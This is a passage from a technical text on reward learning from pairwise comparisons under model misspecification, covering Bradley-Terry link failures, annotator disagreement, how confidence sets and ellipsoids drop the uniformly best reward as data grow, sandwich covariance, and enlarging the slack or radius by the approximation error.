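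The class has two functions. The good one is off by ε everywhere. The bad one is exactly right except on a small region that makes up 1/C of the training distribution, where it is off by √C·ε. Its average squared error in training is (1/C)·Cε² = ε², the same as the good function's. If it were off by slightly less, least squares with infinite data would select it. On a test distribution that lies entirely in the small region, its squared error would then be arbitrarily close to Cε², compared with ε² for the good function.

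Amortila and colleagues prove this for every C ≥ 1 and every ε between 0 and 1 with √C·ε ≤ 1/2. They also prove a matching upper bound for least squares, up to constants, of Cε² plus a sampling term that shrinks as 1/n. Misspecification is therefore amplified by at most a factor of C in the squared error, or √C in the error itself. The same paper gives a regression method that avoids this factor, which shows that least squares causes it, not the class.

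The toy problem is a mild case of this construction. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the spiked reward is wrong by 0.4 on type A, and it would still have the smaller squared error on the data if it were wrong by almost 0.5.

The result concerns directly observed targets. But when margins are bounded, KL divergence and squared error differ by at most a constant factor, so the same mechanism works for comparisons, as the toy problem shows. The construction doesn't establish regret, because a large error may leave the learner's choice of policy unchanged.

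### A wrong reward class or a wrong preference model

In all these examples, the annotators have a true reward and only the class is wrong. Ye and colleagues note that the assumed link between rewards and choices can also be wrong. The proofs for the ellipsoid and the version space require both the class and the link to be correct. Similarly, the measure of approximation error for the logistic loss in *Mind the Gap* (2026) vanishes if preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the class contains the true reward.

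The preference model can fail because its link function, which turns a margin into a probability, is wrong. Suppose annotators choose with normally distributed noise instead of the logistic noise behind σ, and three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. A margin of 1 then gives a preference of 84.1%, and a margin of 2 gives 97.7%. Bradley-Terry would need a margin of 1.67 for each step and 3.76 for both steps together to reproduce these probabilities, but two steps of 1.67 add up to only 3.34. No reward function fits, even if the class contains all of them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that, in general, a Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when the odds of preferring y to y′ have the form h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h.

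"True reward" still has a clear meaning here as the average worth of a response to annotators before noise. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves the link function entirely unknown and aims to learn the policy with the highest reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. Multiplying the reward by a positive number, or adding a term that depends only on the prompt, does not change that policy. Kallus's guarantees still require another kind of realizability, in which the policy class contains the optimal policy. But scale would matter to a pessimistic learner, because multiplying one reward in a confidence set by ten can change the worst case, just as adding a constant can when values are not measured against a reference.

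The other failure is that annotators share no single reward. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) assume that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with a personal reward. Comparisons then do not determine the average reward over annotators, which is a natural choice of "true reward". They prove that for any algorithm and any error bound, there are two annotators and two responses for which the algorithm's estimate of the average reward is off by more than the bound, even when the data give the population's exact preference rates.

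A single Bradley-Terry model can get the sign of the average margin wrong with only three annotators. Suppose two of them prefer response y to y′ with a margin of 2, and the third prefers y′ with a margin of 10. Then y wins 58.7% of comparisons, so the model gives it a margin of +0.35, even though the average margin is −2.

If the reward class is unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, even when annotators disagree. This is essentially the Borda count, a voting rule, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the same account of Bradley-Terry reward learning. The resulting score depends on which other responses are in the pool, which is a reason not to call it the true reward. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding near-copies of an existing response can change the learned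 reward substantially, even if no annotator's preferences change.

*Mind the Gap* notes that no scalar reward can represent cyclic preferences, in which y beats y′, y′ beats y″ and y″ beats y. For such preferences, the regret in the three-term argument is undefined, because it refers to a policy's value under r*. One would have to choose another standard, such as how often a policy's responses beat those of the reference policy.

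A bigger network can help when the reward class is wrong, but it cannot fix a wrong link function or resolve disagreement between annotators. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, make the same point about regression, where a model that assumes Gaussian noise cannot match a heavy-tailed true distribution, however much data it is trained on.

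### Measuring how wrong a class is

Theorems about misspecified classes assume that the misspecification is small in some sense. The most common choice is the uniform measure, which requires some member of the class to be within ε of the truth everywhere. This is a strong assumption, but it doesn't depend on any policy or dataset, so the bound holds whichever policy the optimizer chooses. Even a small uniform error can lead to large regret. In online bandits, where the learner picks actions for T rounds and sees their rewards, no algorithm can in general avoid regret of order εT. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this lower bound to Bogunovic and Krause in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*.

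A weaker assumption is that the squared error is small on average over a distribution of situations and actions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues cite work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that assumes this. If the average is over a fixed dataset, the error may not be small under other policies. A toy class containing only the spiked reward has a root mean square error of 0.08 on the data, against 0.1 for a class containing only the flat reward, so the spiked class is better by this measure. Amortila and colleagues point out that if we assume only that the average error on the training data is small, the factor of C can apply to any method that returns a member of the class.

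Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the error to be small on average under the policies that the learner tries. The error can be very large in states that those policies rarely reach. Over K episodes, their regret bound grows as √K + Kζ, where ζ is the local error, times factors for the size of the problem. The local error is nearly the right quantity for a pessimistic learner. If some reward in the confidence set has an average margin error of at most ζ under the chosen policy, then η is at most ζ. But Li and Yang's learner collects new data from each policy it tries. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this, so it would have to assume a small local error for whatever policy the optimizer might select.

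Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, let the allowed error grow with how bad an action is. If f₀ is the true reward, f* its maximum and f the approximation, they require

|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ ρ·(f* − f₀(x)) for every action x, with ρ < 1.

The approximation must be exact at the best action but may be far off at poor ones. It can never make a poor action rank first, because f(x) is at most f₀(x) plus a fraction of the distance from f₀(x) to f*. A standard optimistic algorithm then has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is below a constant times 1/(d√(log T)) for d features. The 2025 follow-up gives another algorithm for which ρ need only be below a constant times 1/√d. A weaker version of the condition ignores a constant offset between f and f₀. This suits comparisons, which depend only on differences in reward.

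In the toy problem, the best response is the reference, and the gaps are 0.1 for type A and 0.3 for type B. On type A, the spiked reward's error is four times the gap. The flat reward's error on type A equals the gap, so ρ would be 1 and the condition narrowly fails, even though the flat reward identifies the best response. The condition counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although only an overestimate can promote a bad response.

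For objectives with a KL penalty, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to a uniform condition in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. For single-step problems, they consider each reward's largest error on any prompt and response, and define ζ as the smallest such error achievable within the class. The error is in the reward itself, so margins may be off by up to 2ζ. The benchmark changes to the best policy for reward minus the KL penalty. In problems with several steps, they ask the class to approximate the targets that the algorithm actually computes, within a fixed error at every step. Their algorithms learn online from observed rewards and take the misspecification level as an input.

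The KL penalty reduces the loss from a small uniform error in the reward. If a reward is within ζ of the truth everywhere and the penalty has weight w, the policy that is optimal for that reward loses at most ζ²/(2w) on the penalized objective. This bound follows in a few steps from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities. With ζ = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the loss is at most 0.025.

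That bound applies only if the learner uses the reward that attains ζ. The uniform and gap-proportional conditions have the same limitation. They guarantee that the class contains a good reward, but maximum likelihood may converge to a different one.

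## How a set calibrated for a correct class drops its best member

Zhan and colleagues choose the slack of their version space so that the set very probably contains the true reward under realizability. If no reward in the class is correct, the member most worth keeping is the uniformly best reward, because it overestimates no policy by more than ε. But with the same slack, the set excludes this reward once there are enough comparisons, unless it fits the data as well as any other reward in the class.

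### The slack and the deficit

Let Δ be the expected log-likelihood per comparison of the best-fitting reward minus that of the uniformly best reward. After n comparisons, the uniformly best reward trails by about nΔ. For finite and linear classes, the slack grows at most logarithmically with n, so any positive Δ outgrows it in the end. For a fixed slack ζ, the average deficit exceeds the slack when

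n > ζ/Δ.

This is a short derivation, as are the other calculations in this section unless a source is named for them.

In the toy problem, the flat reward is uniformly best but the spiked reward fits best, and Δ is about 0.00043. With a slack of 5, the flat reward's average deficit reaches the slack at about 11,600 comparisons. With a slack of 10·ln n, roughly what ten features might require, it would reach the slack at about 290,000.

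For any class, a margin error of ε lowers expected log-likelihood by at most ε²/8 relative to the truth, and no reward fits better than the truth on average. So Δ is at most ε²/8, and the average deficit stays within the slack at least until n reaches 8ζ/ε². This is 4,000 comparisons in the toy problem, where ε = 0.1, and would be 400,000 if ε were 0.01.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that for learners as flexible as deep neural networks, one can safely assume that the best member of the class is at least approximately correct. If so, a confidence set over a flexible reward class may not exclude the best member until it has more data than any realistic dataset contains. But the remaining error matters more as datasets grow, since a hundred times as many comparisons will expose an error one tenth the size.

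### More data, worse policy

The figure of 11,600 is only an average. The difference in log-likelihood between the two toy rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.07 per comparison. After 10,000 comparisons, the flat reward trails by 4.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so it may well still be in the set or even be ahead. A normal approximation gives these chances and losses for a slack of 5:

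| Comparisons | Chance that the set excludes flat | Chance that the set excludes spiked | Expected loss, pessimistic learner | Expected loss, greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 46% | 9% | 0.046 | 0.073 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 1% | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The pessimistic learner stays with the optimal reference policy as long as the flat reward is in the set. Once only the spiked reward is left, the learner switches to type A and loses 0.1. More data has therefore made the result worse, since the pessimistic learner avoids nearly all of the greedy learner's loss with 1,000 comparisons but makes the same choice as the greedy learner with a million.

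The learner has no sign that anything is wrong, because a set with a single reward has zero spread at every policy.

### The step of the proof that fails

If one of the two toy rewards were true, a slack of 5 would exclude it with probability at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, at any sample size. The reason is a cancellation. Write P*(o) for the true probability of outcome o in a comparison (either response can win) and P_r(o) for its probability under reward r. The likelihood ratio of r against the truth has the expectation

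Σ P*(o)·P_r(o)/P*(o) = Σ P_r(o) = 1.

Over n independent comparisons the ratios multiply, and the expectation of the product is still 1. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds e^ζ with probability at most e^(−ζ). Summing this bound over the M rewards in a finite class gives a slack of log(M/δ). For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace each reward with the upper end of a bracket. The expectation can then rise to (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e, so only the constant changes.

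So far the argument does not need the true reward to belong to the class. It shows that no member fits better than the true reward by more than the slack, which also holds under misspecification if the annotators follow Bradley-Terry. The proof uses realizability only in the next line, to conclude that the true reward is in the set because it is in the class. Without realizability, the proof does not establish which members stay in the set.

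To protect some other reward r′, one would need the same bound with r′ in the denominator:

Σ P*(o)·P_r(o)/P_r′(o).

The terms no longer cancel, and the expectation for the spiked reward against the flat one is about 1.0028 per comparison. After 10,000 comparisons, the product has an expectation of about 2 × 10¹², so Markov's inequality no longer gives a useful bound.

The best-fitting reward loses its guarantee too. The expected likelihood ratio of the flat reward to the spiked one is about 1.0020 per comparison, even though the spiked reward has the higher expected log-likelihood. Both can be true because rare large values affect the average of a ratio much more than the average of its logarithm. The spiked reward will almost surely be in the set in the long run, but at 10,000 comparisons the set excludes it 9% of the time, about 13 times the limit that the slack would guarantee for a correct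 reward.

### Convex classes keep the best-fitting reward

For some classes the missing inequality does hold. In *Universal Inference*, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) split the data in two and fit any estimate they like to one half. Their confidence set contains every member of the class whose likelihood on the other half is at least α times that of the estimate. If the model is correct, the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size, by the cancellation above. But the set is larger than the usual likelihood-ratio set. For normally distributed data in many dimensions, its squared radius is about four times as large.

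They then consider the case where the model is wrong. Suppose the class of probability distributions is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and that it contains the distribution p° with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Then the set contains p° with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof relies on mixing a small share t of another member p into p°. The mixture belongs to the class, so its divergence from the truth cannot be smaller than that of p°. The derivative of this divergence at t = 0 is 1 minus the expected ratio of p to p°. Since the derivative can't be negative, the expected ratio is at most 1, and the rest of the coverage proof holds with p° in place of the truth. If margins are bounded, the same inequality would repair the argument for the version space of Zhan and colleagues, up to constants.

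Wasserman and colleagues list several convex classes, such as all mixtures of a set of base distributions and all densities that are symmetric about a given point. Bradley-Terry models are not on the list, and a small calculation shows that they are not convex in general. Take three responses a, b and c, and two rewards. The first puts a ahead of b by 4 and ties b with c. The second ties a with b and puts b ahead of c by 4. Both put a ahead of c by 4. An equal mixture of their choice probabilities gives:

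| Pair | First reward | Second reward | Mixture | Margin needed for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| b against c | 50% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
| a against c | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 4 |

In a Bradley-Terry model, the first two margins must add up to the third, but here they add up to 2.1 and the third is 4. No reward function produces the mixture, so even the class of all Bradley-Terry models on three responses is not convex.

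The theorem requires the choice probabilities to form a convex set. In a linear reward class, the weight vectors usually form a convex set and the negative log-likelihood is a convex function of them, which makes fitting easy. Neither property guarantees that the choice probabilities form a convex set, because averaging two weight vectors does not average their probabilities.

Some reward classes are convex, however. If every comparison includes the same reference response, no three margins have to add up, so a class that lets each response's reward vary freely within a range is convex. Adding all mixtures of a class's choice probabilities also makes it convex. In the toy problem, where every comparison includes the reference, the mixtures of the flat and the spiked choice probabilities all correspond to rewards. The best-fitting mixture gives type A a 52.4% chance of beating the reference,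 while the true chance is 47.5%. The theorem guarantees that a confidence set built by splitting the data contains this mixture with high probability, but the pessimistic learner will still choose type A as the set shrinks around the mixture.

Wasserman and colleagues also mention raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which some statisticians recommend for robustness. With a fixed slack, a power of 1/2 has the same effect as doubling the slack. In the toy problem, exclusion then happens after about 23,200 comparisons on average, instead of about 11,600.

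### The ellipsoid shrinks around the best-fitting reward

The ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues does better at covering the best-fitting reward, and no better at keeping the uniformly best one. Their proof has three steps:

1. The loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per comparison, has a curvature of at least γ relative to Σ, whatever the annotators chose.
2. The fitted weights θ̂ minimize the loss. If the loss is nearly flat at some other point, the curvature forces θ̂ to be close to that point.
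3. The loss is nearly flat at the true weights θ*. Each comparison contributes a residual times zᵢ to the slope, where the residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. At θ*, every residual has mean zero, so the slope consists only of noise.

Only the third step needs a correct class. Let θ° be the weights that fit best on average for the pairs in the dataset. The residuals at θ° do not each have mean zero, since the model overestimates some probabilities and underestimates others. But their means, each multiplied by zᵢ, sum to zero, because θ° minimizes the expected loss and the slope there is zero. Subtracting the means leaves independent, bounded noise, as in the original proof. (If θ° is on the edge of the permitted set, the expected slope may not be zero, but then the loss rises towards every permitted point and the inequality still holds.) The bound on the slope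 still holds with the same order of magnitude, and the radius β keeps its order of magnitude too. After a change in the universal constant C, the ellipsoid contains θ° with probability at least 1 − δ.

The uniformly best weights are a fixed distance D from θ°, measured in the same norm as the radius. Since θ̂ is within β of θ°, it is at least D − β away from the uniformly best weights, so the ellipsoid must exclude them once β is less than D/2. Because β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, this takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²D²) comparisons. The exception is a class in which the two rewards differ only in directions that no comparison covers, because the ellipsoid remains long in those directions and can still contain the uniformly best reward.

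The same effect appears in a linear version of the toy problem, where the reward class contains all weighted averages of the two rewards, with weight w on spiked and 1 − w on flat. Adding these averages improves the uniformly best member of the class, which is now at w = 1/3. It overestimates both types by only 0.067 and correctly puts both below the reference response, with type A at −0.03. Maximum likelihood converges to w ≈ 0.59, which gives type A a reward of +0.09.

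A standard 95% confidence interval for w extends about 28/√n to each side of the estimate. In a typical sample, it excludes w = 1/3 after about 12,000 comparisons. After about 22,000, it also excludes every w below 0.4, which are exactly the rewards that give type A a negative value. From then on, the pessimistic learner chooses type A. The radius of Zhu and colleagues has larger constants, so the learner would need more comparisons to reach the same result.

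For nonlinear rewards, however, such as those of a neural network trained in all its layers, their bound on the estimation error contains a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves in its parameters and does not shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. A set with this bound as its radius might never exclude the uniformly best reward, but its lower bounds would not tighten beyond a certain point.

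### Why ordinary standard errors fail as well

The ellipsoid covers θ° partly because its radius comes from crude bounds. The proof bounds every residual above by 1 and every slope of σ below by its smallest possible value. To get a smaller set, a statistician would normally take the radius from the curvature of the likelihood, but under misspecification that radius can be too small for the set to cover even θ°.

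Two matrices determine the correct size. Let m be the margin that θ° predicts for a comparison with feature difference z, let y be 1 or 0 for its outcome, and let σ′ be the slope of σ. Then

- H, the average of σ′(m)·zzᵀ, is the curvature of the expected loss, and
- S, the average of (y − σ(m))²·zzᵀ, measures how much each comparison's contribution to the slope varies.

In large samples, θ̂ − θ° is approximately H⁻¹ times an average of n random contributions, so its covariance is

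H⁻¹SH⁻¹/n.

This is the sandwich covariance, named for the two copies of H⁻¹ around S. If the model is correct, the average squared residual at a predicted probability q is q(1 − q), which is also the slope σ′(m). S then equals H, so the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n, the usual covariance.

If the true probability is p instead of q, the average squared residual is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)(1 − 2q).

The extra term is positive if the model is overconfident, for instance if it predicts 95% when the true probability is 80%. The average squared residual is then 0.18, while the usual formula assumes 0.05. Underconfident predictions have the opposite effect, so the usual standard errors can also be too large.

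Suppose again that the reward is θ times the number of extra pages. In half the comparisons, one answer is a page longer than the other and wins 98% of the time. In the other half, it is four pages longer and wins 92% of the time. The best-fitting θ is about 1, which predicts win rates of 73% and 98%. The prediction is too low for the first kind of pair and too high for the second, and the second counts 16 times as much in both matrices because z is squared. S is then about 2.8 times H. With 1,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval is θ̂ ± 0.13 and contains the best-fitting θ only about 76% of the time. The sandwich formula gives θ̂ ± 0.21.

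Slacks taken from statistical tables have the same defect. Spokoiny and Zhilova (2015), in *Bootstrap Confidence Sets Under Model Misspecification*, recall that under a correct model, twice the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted and the true parameter approaches a chi-squared distribution, which depends only on the number of parameters. A slack of 1.92 therefore gives 95% coverage when there is one parameter. If the model is wrong, the target becomes the best-fitting parameter, and the gap's distribution depends on the unknown distribution of the data. In the example with extra pages, a slack of 1.92 also gives only 76% coverage. Spokoiny and Zhilova estimate the slack by resampling instead.

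S and H also show when the likelihood-ratio step fails for the best-fitting reward. For weights θ° + u with small u, the expected likelihood ratio against θ° is approximately 1 + uᵀ(S − H)u/2. It exceeds 1 in the directions where S is larger than H, which are also the directions where the usual standard errors are too small.

Correcting the covariance changes the size and shape of the set but leaves it centred on the same estimate. In the class of weighted averages of flat and spiked, S and H differ by only about 0.2%, because the chances of winning are all close to one half, so the outcomes have a variance of about 1/4 under any of these rewards. The sandwich interval for w is therefore practically the same as the usual one, and it excludes the uniformly best reward after about the same amount of data.

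### Empty sets and falsely narrow sets

All the sets so far use a relative threshold, keeping rewards that fit nearly as well as the best fit or lie close to it. Such a set always contains the best fit, so it is never empty, even when every reward in the class fits badly.

An absolute threshold requires each reward to fit well by a fixed standard. The original version space, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it, is an example. It assumes noiseless data and a class that contains the true function, and it eliminates a hypothesis after a single mistake. If the class is wrong, every hypothesis will make a mistake given enough varied data, and the version space will become empty. An empty set gives no lower bounds and no policy, but it does show that the assumptions are false.

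Noisy comparisons need a statistical version of this rule. In the toy problem, the learner could reject any reward whose predicted chance of winning, for either type, is more than three standard errors from the observed rate. A correct reward would fail this test about 0.5% of the time. In a typical sample, the flat reward fails on type B after about 3,800 comparisons, and the spiked reward fails on type A after about 5,700, leaving the set empty from then on. At that point, a learner using the relative threshold would usually still have both rewards. Later it would have only the wrong one, and it would get no warning at either stage.

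However, the absolute rule is also dangerous between about 3,800 and 5,700 comparisons, when it has rejected the flat reward but still keeps the spiked one, so a pessimistic learner would choose type A. The test also depends on pooling thousands of comparisons into two types. If annotators compared each pair of responses only once, the learner would have no observed rates to check and would have to decide which pairs to group.

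Econometricians have described both outcomes. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, study models that predict several possible outcomes without determining which will occur. In one example, two firms decide whether to enter a market that may have room for only one, and under the model either could be the one that enters. The data then usually narrow the parameters to a set of values rather than a single one. If the model is wrong, they write, this set "may be spuriously tight or empty", confidence sets can cover far less often than they should, and readers may take the tightness as a sign that the data are informative. They also report Andrews and Kwon's 2024 result that misspecification can make confidence sets too tight while statistical tests have little power to detect it. A learner therefore can't rely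 on a test to detect misspecification before the set becomes too narrow.

A set can be narrow because of the class as well as the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a classifier that labels points inside a rectangle as positive. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles consistent with their sample agree on the labels of two of three new points. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the rectangles consistent with the same sample disagree about all three. A learner that wrongly rules out tilted rectangles would be certain about two of the points and might be wrong about both.

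## Enlarging the set by the approximation error

The uniformly best reward drops out of the version space because its log-likelihood deficit grows in proportion to the number of comparisons n, while the slack grows at most logarithmically. The natural fix is to let the slack grow in proportion to n too. This requires a value for ε, the largest margin error of the uniformly best reward, which we assume for now that the learner knows. The calculations below are short derivations except where a source is cited.

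### A slack that keeps the uniformly best reward

The version space compares each reward with the best fit r̂. It is easier to compare both the reward and r̂ with the true reward r*, even though r* is not in the class.

The best-fitting reward r̂ is unlikely to fit the data much better than the true reward r*. Lemma 1 of Zhan and colleagues gives ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r*) ≤ ζ with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is the original slack, log(M/δ) for a class of M rewards. As explained above, this bound holds whether or not the class contains r*.

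The expected log-likelihood of the uniformly best reward, r̃, also cannot be much lower than that of the true reward. If the margin of r̃ on a comparison is off by e, the expected shortfall is the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and those of r̃, which equals e²/2 times the slope of σ at some point between the true margin and that of r̃. Since |e| is at most ε and the slope is at most 1/4, the shortfall is at most ε²/8, the bound used earlier.

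The actual shortfall also depends on which responses the annotators chose. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, and the shortfall differs by |e| between them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total over n comparisons exceeds its expectation by more than ε√(n·log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ.

Adding the pieces gives the enlarged slack

ζ_ε = ζ + nε²/8 + ε√(n·log(1/δ)/2),

and a version space with this slack contains r̃ with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The last two terms together never exceed nε²/4 + log(1/δ), so a slack of order log(M/δ) + nε² is enough.

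The fluctuation term matters most in small datasets. The random part of the shortfall has a standard deviation of at most ε√n/2, which is larger than nε²/8 until n reaches 16/ε², or 1,600 comparisons in the toy problem. With an original slack of 5 and log(1/δ) = 5, the toy problem gives:

| Comparisons | Average deficit of flat (standard deviation) | Original slack | Enlarged slack |
|---|---|---|---|
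| 1,000 | 0.4 (2) | 5 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 (7) | 5 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 43 (22) | 5 | 180 |
| 1,000,000 | 431 (70) | 5 | 1,413 |

At 100,000 comparisons, the original set nearly always excludes the flat reward. The first two terms of the enlarged slack alone add up to 130, about four standard deviations above the average deficit, so the enlarged set keeps the flat reward. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses the reference policy again and loses nothing. This remains true at a million comparisons, because the enlarged slack grows faster than the deficit.

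The slack looks larger than necessary here because the derivation bounds how far the flat reward trails the truth, while the learner sees only how far it trails the spiked reward. After 100,000 comparisons, the flat reward trails the truth by about 123, close to the bound of 125, and the spiked reward trails the truth by 80, which leaves a difference of 43. If type A made up 0.1% of comparisons instead of 4%, the spiked reward would fit almost as well as the truth, and the difference would be about 121. A learner that knows only ε therefore cannot safely use a much smaller multiple of nε².

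The same slack also works when the link function is wrong, if ε measures the distance between the margins of r̃ and the log-odds of the annotators' actual choices. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise and responses worth 0, 1 and 2, rewards of 0, 1.81 and 3.62 come within 0.14 of the log-odds for every pair, so a slack computed with ε = 0.14 keeps these rewards in the set. But their margins are almost twice the true ones, and the regret bound below needs margins that are close to the true ones.

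### How far the members can be from the truth

A larger set has more members that undervalue a good policy, so we also need to know how bad a member can be. A second lemma in the proof of Zhan and colleagues converts a reward's log-likelihood deficit into a bound on the error in its choice probabilities. Like the first lemma, it does not require r* to be in the class. One way to prove it uses the square root of the likelihood ratio between a reward and the truth. For one comparison, the expectation of this square root is below 1 by an amount that grows with the difference between their choice probabilities. These expectations multiply over n comparisons, so a reward with badly wrong probabilities almost certainly has a much lower likelihood than the truth.

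For a finite class this gives explicit constants. Every member r of the enlarged set has a log-likelihood within ζ_ε of the best fit. The best fit does at least as well as r̃, and r̃ is within nε²/4 + log(1/δ) of the truth. If we use the simpler slack log(M/δ) + log(1/δ) + nε²/4, every member therefore trails the truth by at most

nε²/2 + log(M/δ) + 2·log(1/δ).

Let γ be the smallest slope of σ over all the margins that the class and the true reward can produce. Applying the lemma and dividing by γ to turn probabilities into margins, we get

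mean squared margin error of r on the data distribution ≤ (1/γ²)·(ε²/2 + 5·log(M/δ)/n)

for every r in the set at once. All three events (the best fit does not beat the truth by too much, r̃ does not trail it by too much, and the lemma holds) occur together with probability at least 1 − 3δ.

More data shrinks this error to zero under realizability, but only to about 0.71·ε/γ when no reward in the class is correct. Since γ is at most 1/4, that is at least 2.8ε, so the bound allows the set to contain reward models noticeably worse than the one we wanted to keep.

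### The regret bound

The regret of the chosen policy π̂ against a comparison policy π† is at most the width of the set at π† plus η, the smallest amount by which a reward in the set overestimates the value of π̂. Because the enlarged set contains r̃, η is at most ε whichever policy the optimizer selects.

The width is at most the coverage coefficient C(π†) of Zhan and colleagues times the largest root mean square margin error in the set. Together,

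J(π†, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ (C(π†)/γ)·√(5·log(M/δ)/n) + (1 + 0.71·C(π†)/γ)·ε.

The first term is statistical and vanishes as comparisons accumulate. The second is a floor that no amount of data removes.

Enlarging the set makes the coverage coefficient depend only on the comparison policy again, so the bound holds no matter how poorly the data cover π̂. But the bound then has a floor of several times ε, which it would not have if the class contained the correct reward.

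The class no longer contains the true reward, and a member may fit the data perfectly yet undervalue π†, which makes C(π†) infinite. Density-ratio coverage rules out an infinite coefficient, because the earlier bound on C(π†) by the square root of the density ratio still holds.

If the comparison policy is the reference, then C(π₀) = 0 and the bound reduces to ε, so the pessimistic policy is never worse than the reference by more than ε, at any sample size. In the toy problem this guarantees a loss of at most 0.1, which happens to equal the long-run loss under the original set, so the theorem alone does not show the benefit there. The benefit appears if type A is truly worth −0.3 and the spiked reward gives it +0.15, with everything else as before. The flat reward is still off by 0.1 on both types, and the spiked reward still fits better, with an average divergence of 0.0010 against 0.0012.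 The original set eventually retains only the spiked reward, so the learner switches to type A and loses 0.3. With the enlarged set, the learner cannot lose more than 0.1, and in fact it stays with the reference and loses nothing.

The bound can be weak against other policies. For a policy that always gives type A in the original toy problem, C is 1 and 1/γ is about 4.1, so the floor is 0.39. All the true rewards lie between −0.3 and 0, so a guarantee of that size gives no information.

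### A larger radius for the ellipsoid

For linear rewards, the starting point is ordinary regression, where the learner observes rewards directly. Suppose the best linear function is within ε of the true reward everywhere. Its approximation errors on the n observations then form a vector of length at most ε√n. Least squares projects the observations onto the space of linear predictions, and this projection never makes a vector longer, so the approximation errors shift the vector of fitted values by at most ε√n.

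Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, add a term of this size to the radius of their ellipsoid. They measure distance with a matrix that sums over observations, whereas the matrix Σ of Zhu and colleagues averages over comparisons. On that averaged scale, the added term is ε.

For comparisons, the steps of the earlier proof still work if we centre the argument on the uniformly best weights θ̃:

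1. At θ̃, each comparison's residual has a mean equal to the true probability minus the predicted one. A margin error of at most ε changes a probability by at most ε/4, because σ is never steeper than 1/4.
2. By the same projection argument, these means contribute at most ε/4 to the slope of the loss at θ̃, measured in the norm that goes with Σ. The rest of the slope is noise, as before.
3. The slope of the loss changes by at least γ per unit of distance, and at the fitted weights θ̂ it does not point towards any better permitted weights. The distance from θ̃ to θ̂ is therefore at most the size of the slope at θ̃ divided by γ.

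The enlarged radius is

β_ε = β + ε/(4γ),

after a change in the universal constant in β. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^m + e^(−m)), where m is the largest margin that the class allows. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, also put the largest margin in the exponents when they restate the original radius, as the proof of Zhu and colleagues does.

When all margins are small, 4γ is close to 1 and the addition is close to ε, as in regression. It grows quickly with the range of margins:

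| Largest margin | Addition to the radius, ε/(4γ) | First-order estimate, ε/(2√γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3ε | 1.1ε |
| 2 | 2.4ε | 1.5ε |
| 3 | 5.5ε | 2.4ε |
| 4 | 14ε | 3.8ε |

The last column comes from a finer calculation, which weights each comparison by the slope of σ at its own margin instead of using the steepest slope in one step and the flattest in another. The calculation holds only to first order in ε, but it suggests that much of the factor of 14 comes from loose bounds.

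The padded-answer example shows that some addition to the radius is unavoidable. The fitted reward per extra page, θ, converges to 1, but the uniformly best value is θ = −0.25, where the largest margin error is 1.25. The distance between the two values is also 1.25, exactly ε, so no smaller addition would keep the uniformly best reward in the set. With a radius of 1.25, θ runs from −0.25 to 2.25. The informative answer has an LCB of −0.25 and the padded answer −0.5, so the learner rejects both and gives the short answer. Its regret against the informative answer falls from 1.5, the regret of the padded answer, to 1.

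In the linear version of the toy problem, where w is the weight on the spiked reward, the enlargement does no harm. The original interval shrinks around w ≈ 0.59 as comparisons accumulate, but with ε = 0.067 the enlarged one always extends at least about 0.49 to either side. It therefore always reaches down to w ≈ 0.1, where type A is worth −0.15, so the learner stays with the reference however many comparisons it has.

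The regret bound for the ellipsoid has the same form as for the version space. With u(π†) for the average feature vector of π† minus that of π₀,

J(π†, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ 2·(β + ε/(4γ))·√(u(π†)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u(π†)) + 2ε.

One ε pays for η. The other pays for the chance that r̃ itself undervalues the comparison policy.

### Enlarged sets in published work

Several papers prove regret bounds with sets enlarged in this way, mostly for online learners that are optimistic rather than pessimistic. An optimistic learner chooses the policy with the highest value under any reward in its set, tries it, and observes the result. If that value was too high, the new data correct the error.

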